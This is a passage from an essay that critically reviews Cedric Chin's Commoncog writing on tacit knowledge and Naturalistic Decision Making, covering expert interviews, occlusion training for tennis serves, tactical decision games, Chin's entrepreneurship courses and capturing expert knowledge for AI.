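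They checked the changelog and found nothing. The colleague said this was a mistake and there was probably a second changelog. Zerfas had never heard of a project having two, but he found the second one, along with the "-v" change and the one-line fix.

Zerfas asked the colleague why he was so sure that the changelog was wrong, rather than his own guess. The colleague shrugged and said that "-v" was a universal symbol. He hadn't really considered alternatives. Zerfas concluded that some naming conventions were much more common than he had realised, and that he could use them as clues in future.

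The case fits the RPD model fairly well, since a cue led straight to a diagnosis, an expectation and an action. But when the expectation failed, the colleague kept his diagnosis and doubted the evidence. He was right, but the interview doesn't explain how he knew to do that. His reason, "It's a universal symbol", would have been just as good if he had been wrong. Zerfas learned something useful about naming conventions, but not the judgement that had impressed him.

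Zerfas says his memory of the case is "dusty", and he is one satisfied reader whom Chin chose to interview. He might have learned just as quickly by asking his colleagues his own questions. His practical advice is still useful. He asked about alternatives perhaps 50 times before realising that he should keep asking "What else?" until the expert had no more to offer. He also warns that the answers can accumulate without a theory to connect them.

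### Whether experts' explanations are true

All these interviews depend on experts' accounts of their own thinking, which the experts may be inventing. If recognition happens outside awareness, as the RPD model suggests, an expert who has to give a reason may produce one that merely sounds sensible.

In his book *Sources of Power*, which Commoncog quotes at length, Klein admits that nearly all his team's studies rely on introspection, and that "no one can confidently believe what the decision makers say". He defends the method by arguing that geologists and astronomers don't run controlled experiments either, that other researchers can repeat the interviews and have done so, and that laboratory findings may not hold outside the laboratory. He would judge NDM by whether its ideas and applications make a difference.

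Chin says Klein "weasels out" by criticising laboratory methods. Repeating the interviews doesn't help much either, because 20 firefighters who give the same explanation may all have learned it at the fire academy. Klein's suggestion to judge the field by its results is better, and the surgical trials are a test of that kind. But they only show that the material helps learners, who could benefit from a sensible explanation even if it isn't how the expert really decides.

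That is enough for Chin, who argues that scientists need to know what is true, while someone trying to get better at a job needs to know what works for them. This is reasonable when trying an idea takes only a few conversations. But what works can be hard to judge, because people usually improve at a job over time whatever they do, and may credit whichever method they were using.

To reduce the risk of false explanations, Chin suggests that a learner describe a past problem to an expert in the order it happened, without revealing how it ended. The expert's follow-up questions then show what they are looking for, so the learner doesn't have to rely on the expert's account of their own thinking. Researchers can also identify cues without asking for any explanation, as in experiments on tennis players.

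An expert can also describe their thinking accurately and still have poor judgement. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors in judgement, addressed this problem in a 2009 paper. They concluded that, however confident a person feels, their intuition deserves trust only if the situation is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

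Neonatal nurses get fairly good feedback, because they see many babies and usually find out within days whether one was ill. Hieu's colleagues could see whether his software designs still worked when clients changed their minds. An executive who makes a few large acquisitions in a career gets much less feedback, and it arrives years later, when the economy has also affected the results. Before interviewing someone like that, a learner should check how their past decisions turned out.

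## Training with videos and simulations, and who uses the ideas

A good interview gives the learner notes on what an expert notices and expects, but reading them isn't enough to learn the skill. Chin thinks learners need exercises, because lectures have the same problem as Hieu's rules, which all had exceptions. In a military example from Commoncog, an instructor could tell new officers that when time is short, they should give orders first and report to headquarters later. The officers still wouldn't know when to follow the rule, because sometimes headquarters needs the report first, such as when other troops are about to walk into a trap. Chin thinks officers learn to tell these situations apart by making decisions in many of them.

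In Commoncog's *The Tricky Thing About Creating Training Programs*, Chin says he couldn't find a general guide to designing such exercises in the NDM literature, so he collected three examples from the NDM podcast. He suggests that in each, researchers work out how experts think and then get novices to simulate that thinking. That description doesn't really fit one of them, a computer system that helps police analysts investigate crime, because it is a tool and not a course. It fits the tennis drill and the Marine training game better.

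### Reading a tennis serve

A fast serve arrives too soon for the receiver to wait to see where it is going, so good players start reading it before the server hits the ball. To find out when they pick up the information, psychologists use a method called temporal occlusion. They film serves from the receiver's position, cut the video to black around the moment of contact, and ask viewers what the serve was.

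Peter Fadde, who turned the test into a training method, said on the podcast that experts and novices can both tell a flat serve from a slice or a kick serve if the clip runs until 67 milliseconds after contact. If it stops just before contact, experts are still right 85 per cent of the time, while novices do much worse. If it stops even earlier, both groups are guessing. Fadde says the experts' advantage lies between 50 milliseconds before contact and 50 milliseconds after.

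In the drill, learners start with clips that run past contact, from which nearly anyone can identify the serve, and move on to clips that stop earlier and earlier. The aim is to identify the serve 50 milliseconds before contact, as the experts do. Fadde built a similar programme for a college baseball team and says it measurably improved batting average.

Published studies support the general idea better than the exact numbers. *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions* (Jalali, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes an early study in which experts still beat chance when the video stopped 42 milliseconds before contact. But *Probing Expert Anticipation With the Temporal Occlusion Paradigm* (Farrow, Abernethy and Jackson, 2005) reports a smaller advantage in a test that asked 11 skilled and 16 novice players whether serves were going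 left or right. With the video stopped at contact, the two groups together were right about 74 per cent of the time. Across all the cut-off points, the skilled players scored only about four percentage points higher than the novices, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, players tried to return real serves while wearing goggles that went dark. Novices did no better than guessing until they had seen the ball in flight, while skilled players picked up useful information in the last 300 milliseconds before contact. This fits Fadde's account, but only nine skilled players and seven novices had enough usable trials. Farrow and colleagues say the expert advantage is usually clearest in those 300 milliseconds, a longer period than Fadde's 50.

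Tennis experts also scored well below 85 per cent in *The influence of expertise on brain activation of the action observation network*, predicting 65 per cent of tennis serves correctly. Volleyball experts scored 61 per cent. Neither result refutes Fadde, because scores depend on the task and the cut-off point, and judging a serve's direction differs from naming its type. But Chin quotes the 85 per cent without naming a study, so it's best treated as a figure from a podcast.

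Fadde's account of the cues is more doubtful. He says that hiding the racket barely affects experts, while hiding the server's lower body makes them much worse. Jackson and Mogan, in *Advance visual information, awareness and anticipation skill*, found that the useful information came from the ball toss and from the arm and racket. According to Jalali and colleagues' summary of that study, experts still beat chance when the lower body was hidden, but not when the toss was hidden.

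Fadde also says that experts can't explain what they see and make things up if pressed. But the more expert players in Jackson and Mogan's study were more aware of the information they were using, and the professionals interviewed for *Returning Serve in Tennis* mostly named the toss. So players can put part of this skill into words. Practice still makes sense, because a beginner who knows to watch the toss has to learn what a slice toss looks like and recognise it in a fraction of a second.

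The evidence that the drill works is fairly good. *Accelerating Visual Anticipation in Sport Through Temporal Occlusion Training* (Müller, Morris-Binelli and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies with 248 participants in sports including tennis, cricket and handball. People who trained this way improved by 1.21 standard deviations more than control groups, and by 0.85 more in tests on the field. The groups were small, often eight to ten people, and the analysis couldn't establish whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

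Much of the gain might also come from watching a lot of video and guessing. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of progressive temporal-occlusion training on early anticipation of forehand drop-shot direction* with 78 students who played badminton, 72 of whom finished. Two groups did 16 sessions of 50 clips and learned after each guess whether they were right. One group always saw the first 200 milliseconds of the shuttle's flight. The other group's clips stopped earlier over the weeks, until they ended 80 milliseconds before the racket hit the shuttle.

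In a test where the video stopped at contact, the group with shrinking clips improved by nearly 12 percentage points and the other video group by 6. The gap was similar when the video stopped 40 milliseconds before contact, but there was no clear gap at 80 milliseconds. So cutting the video short seems to improve on ordinary video practice, at least on a screen. Nobody tested the students on court. The trial also had no group that only heard an explanation of what to look for, so it doesn't show that exercises work better than lectures.

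The drill is another case where NDM training and deliberate practice overlap, because it isolates one small part of tennis, gives immediate feedback and gets harder as the learner improves. Fadde calls it "drill and practice".

### Playing the adversary

The Marine game trained a broader kind of judgement. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the researcher Jennifer Phillips and her colleagues interviewed Marines who were good at sensing danger from roadside bombs. Many of the cues were local. In one town, a rug over a balcony meant an attack that evening, but in the next town it might mean nothing. But the best Marines all looked at the ground from the attacker's point of view.

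The team therefore added a module to an existing military video game in which trainees played the adversary. The graphics were only fairly realistic, but Phillips thought it mattered more that the game made trainees think through the problem from the adversary's side, a quality NDM researchers call cognitive fidelity. She describes the result as very successful, and Commoncog's *Accelerated Expertise* says trainees needed only a few hours of play. Neither gives figures on whether players spotted more danger afterwards than trainees who had only had a briefing.

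### Watching experts on video

Most readers can't commission a video game, but they can use YouTube. In September 2019 the writer Samo Burja argued that cheap cameras and YouTube would spread skills that people learn mainly by imitation, because experts could now film themselves at work. Chin built on this in Commoncog's *How to Use YouTube to Learn Tacit Knowledge* (2020), which recommends watching a few instructional videos and then spending the rest of the time watching experts use the skill in practice.

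The judo throw uchimata, for example, is usually taught as lifting the opponent with the hip. In competition, many top players instead lift the opponent's leg and tilt him over, which is simpler. But when asked to demonstrate the throw, they perform the textbook version first, so a student who relied on their explanation would learn the wrong movement.

For the details, Chin turned to the Malaysian judo coach Oon Yeoh, who had noticed that players from countries with little judo watch far more video than players from strong ones. Without the judo, his advice is roughly this:

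- Collect many examples of an expert using a technique and look for what they have in common.
- Pay attention to what happens before and after.
- Watch the attempts that fail and work out what was different.
- Look for small variations and the reasons for them.
- Slow the video down.

Oon gives the example of a player called Takato, who uses his version of one throw only against left-handers who are trying to push his head down. Someone who watched a single clip would probably miss that condition.

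Chin suggests that programmers watch livestreams of people coding. He watches for the moment when an experienced programmer decides to restructure part of a program, and asks what prompted the decision. He once found a famous conference talk on simplicity profound but had no idea how to use it in his own work.

Chin wrote "I haven't tried this yet" about applying Oon's advice outside judo. The advice probably works best where the result is visible on film. A throw succeeds or fails within seconds, but a program's structure may cause trouble a year after the stream ends. Viewers could also be wrong about why something worked, and watching the video won't correct the mistake. A partial remedy, borrowed from the tennis drill, is to pause before the expert acts, guess what comes next and then press play.

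### Two theories of learning

Chin eventually found the guide he had been missing in *Accelerated Expertise*, a 2016 book by Robert Hoffman and five co-authors. He wrote on the forum page for *The Tricky Thing About Creating Training Programs* that the hosts of the NDM podcast had pointed him to it. The book grew out of meetings that the US Air Force's research laboratory held in 2008 and 2009. It recommends much the same steps as Chin did on Hacker News, from interviewing experts to training on simulated cases. Two theories explain why this should work.

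Cognitive Flexibility Theory, which Rand Spiro and colleagues published in 1988, concerns fields where the same concept looks different from case to case. Learners who start with a simplified version tend to hold on to it and apply it where it doesn't fit. Spiro and colleagues therefore recommend comparing many varied cases instead of starting simple and adding complications gradually. Learners can then combine pieces of several cases when they meet a new one.

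Cognitive Transformation Theory, by Klein and Holly Baxter, starts from the beliefs about cause and effect that a learner already has. Klein and Baxter call a wrong belief a knowledge shield if it is good enough to let the learner explain away contrary evidence. More facts may just make such a belief more elaborate, so training has to get the learner to give it up.

Commoncog's *Our First Accelerated Expertise Course* illustrates this with another judo example. Novices think the sport is about throws, but a throw often fails because the opponent still has a strong grip. Chin likes to stand beside a junior player and describe the grips while others spar. Afterwards, the player can work out why they keep losing and look for solutions without him.

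The book's claims are more cautious than its title suggests. Hoffman and his co-authors suspect that training can speed up only some stages, such as the step from senior apprentice to junior journeyman, and that mastery may still take ten years. They say it is nearly impossible to isolate what makes a programme succeed in real working conditions. They don't rule out teaching basic skills, and some of the programmes they describe state general principles at the start.

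### Chin's courses

Chin and the case writer Rhea Purohit first tried this on paying students in July and August 2025, in a four-week online course about finding product-market fit, the point at which a product meets real demand. Commoncog's *What We Learnt From Speedrunning the Idea Maze* describes the course. Students studied ten companies and looked for surprising similarities and differences. The main concept was effectuation, Saras Sarasvathy's account of how experienced entrepreneurs think. They start from what they have, risk only what they can afford to lose, and turn customers, suppliers and others into partners.

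Chin introduced effectuation only at the end of the second week. Until then, students had trouble comparing the cases, and he concluded that the concept should come first. This supports Skycak's argument for explicit teaching, since the cases became more useful once Chin had explained what to look for.

One participant told Chin that the course "basically teaches you to be an entrepreneur". Chin writes that some students understood the material and others struggled. Those who understood it were often already doing something entrepreneurial and wanted better words for what they did. It is therefore unclear how much the course changed anyone's thinking.

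The second course ran in January and February 2026. Commoncog's sales page, *Speedrunning the Idea Maze*, offered 45 places at $1,500 each. Students had a 90-minute call and about two hours of other work each week. This time they also received business scenarios as private podcast episodes and had to say what they would do. Chin withheld direct feedback on several scenarios because, according to Cognitive Transformation Theory, people who get very clear feedback may not learn to judge their own results.

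Chin was pleased with the second course and saw early signs that it had made students more entrepreneurial. But he admits that he could not assess how they thought at the start, or how well they were learning effectuation. He does not report in either of his accounts how many students went on to start a business or launch a product. Commoncog's *Announcing Cohort Two of Speedrunning the Idea Maze* cites the use of Cognitive Flexibility Theory by the US military, among others, as evidence for buyers that the approach works. That is a reason to try the theory, but it is little evidence that a four-week business course on Zoom works.

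### A tactical decision game

On 13 August 2026, Commoncog members played a tactical decision game (TDG) run by John Schmitt. Schmitt wrote *Warfighting*, the Marine Corps manual that calls for junior leaders to improvise, and he invented TDGs to train them to do so. According to Commoncog's *Tactical Decision Game with John Schmitt*, the session was limited to 20 participants, with an hour for the game and an hour for discussion. Jared Peterson had run a similar session for members a few weeks earlier.

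Chin explains the format with a published scenario. The player leads a patrol of lightly armoured vehicles and spots an enemy column that will arrive in less than ten minutes. The facilitator reads this aloud, so nobody can go back over the details, and then takes questions for about 15 minutes. Next, the facilitator asks one person for their orders, then their reasoning. Others object and have to give orders of their own. Then the situation develops and they start again.

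Chin thinks the game works because players hear how everyone else reads the situation. One player wonders which way the column will turn, and another says that reporting to headquarters can wait. Each remark gives the others something to notice, expect or prioritize, which they can use again in a different situation. The game also fits a battle that might take days into an hour or two.

Nearly all the players in Schmitt's session were civilians, and Chin reports that it was "incredibly stressful" and "a total blast". One participant wrote afterwards that everyone understands the need to prioritise, but that dropping a goal they had been given felt visceral. These comments describe how the evening felt, and Chin reports no test of whether anybody made better decisions afterwards. Schmitt did describe an informal test, in which Marine leaders can watch how a soldier's questions and orders change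 over many games.

Chin wants to adapt the games for business. The recommended decision in an established scenario usually comes from skilled past players, but in a new scenario it is whatever the group agrees on, so Chin advises having at least one skilled person in the room. A group of inexperienced founders could agree on a bad plan and become more confident in it.

### Who has taken up the ideas

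There is more evidence that people read Chin than that he changed what they do. Zerfas, the engineer at Lyft, is the clearest case of a reader who used the methods at work and described the results. Other readers have passed the ideas on. Moontower Meta's *Summary of a Summary* condenses Chin's account of *Accelerated Expertise* and adds that traders also compete against opponents who keep changing their tactics. sandfox (2021) saved a point-by-point summary of the argument on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The MetaFilter thread about the series took its title from Fadde's question about what experience gives people.

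Commoncog also quotes a marketing director, Benyamin Elias, who says Chin's writing on expertise is truer to the research than anyone else's. The praise is presumably sincere, but Commoncog chose to publish it. Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe, lists the essays with its film series *Tacit*. The listing brings the essays to technology readers, but it doesn't show that they influenced the films.

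The best-known related project on the rationalist forum LessWrong is a collection of tacit knowledge videos. Like Chin's advice about YouTube, it builds on Burja's essay, so it is evidence of Burja's influence rather than Chin's.

### Extracting knowledge for AI

Companies worried about losing their experts' knowledge long before they could give it to AI models. In one story from *Accelerated Expertise*, a senior engineer who looked after protective relays in New York's power network retired, and four engineers, each with ten years' experience, took over. Then a car hit a pole and knocked out two lines, which had dozens of kinds of relay between them, some of them 50 years old. The company had to bring the retired engineer back. The book suggests that organisations keep large libraries of difficult cases, both to train people and to preserve what they know.

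The current version of this idea is the "company brain". Pike (2026) observes in *The Brains of the Operation* that most of the information companies store goes unused, and that better AI tools make more of it worth recording and acting on. Chin has written an essay for paying members called *Tacit Knowledge, Company Brains, and AI*. According to its public summary on Commoncog, a company can extract its people's tacit knowledge and use it to augment expertise, "though not in a way you might expect".

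In his public essay on decision games, Chin says that in 2026 AI mostly speeds up people who are already good at their work, though he allows that this may not last. He also warns against assuming that a written list of what an expert would notice, expect, prioritise and do in one situation is enough to teach a model. Such a list leaves out people's ability to understand a new situation by piecing together parts of old ones, which is how a practised driver can cope with a flock of sheep on a mountain road in Pakistan without having met one before.

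In support, Commoncog quotes Peterson, who argues that AI systems generalise from examples and so need representative ones, while human experts collect cases and can learn from unusual ones. The warning about lists fits the case of the aircraft maintenance officers, whose reasoning Klein could only partly turn into formulas. The contrast with AI is weaker, because neither Chin nor Peterson tests it on a current model. A company could also give a model a library of difficult cases like the one Chin wants to use to train people.
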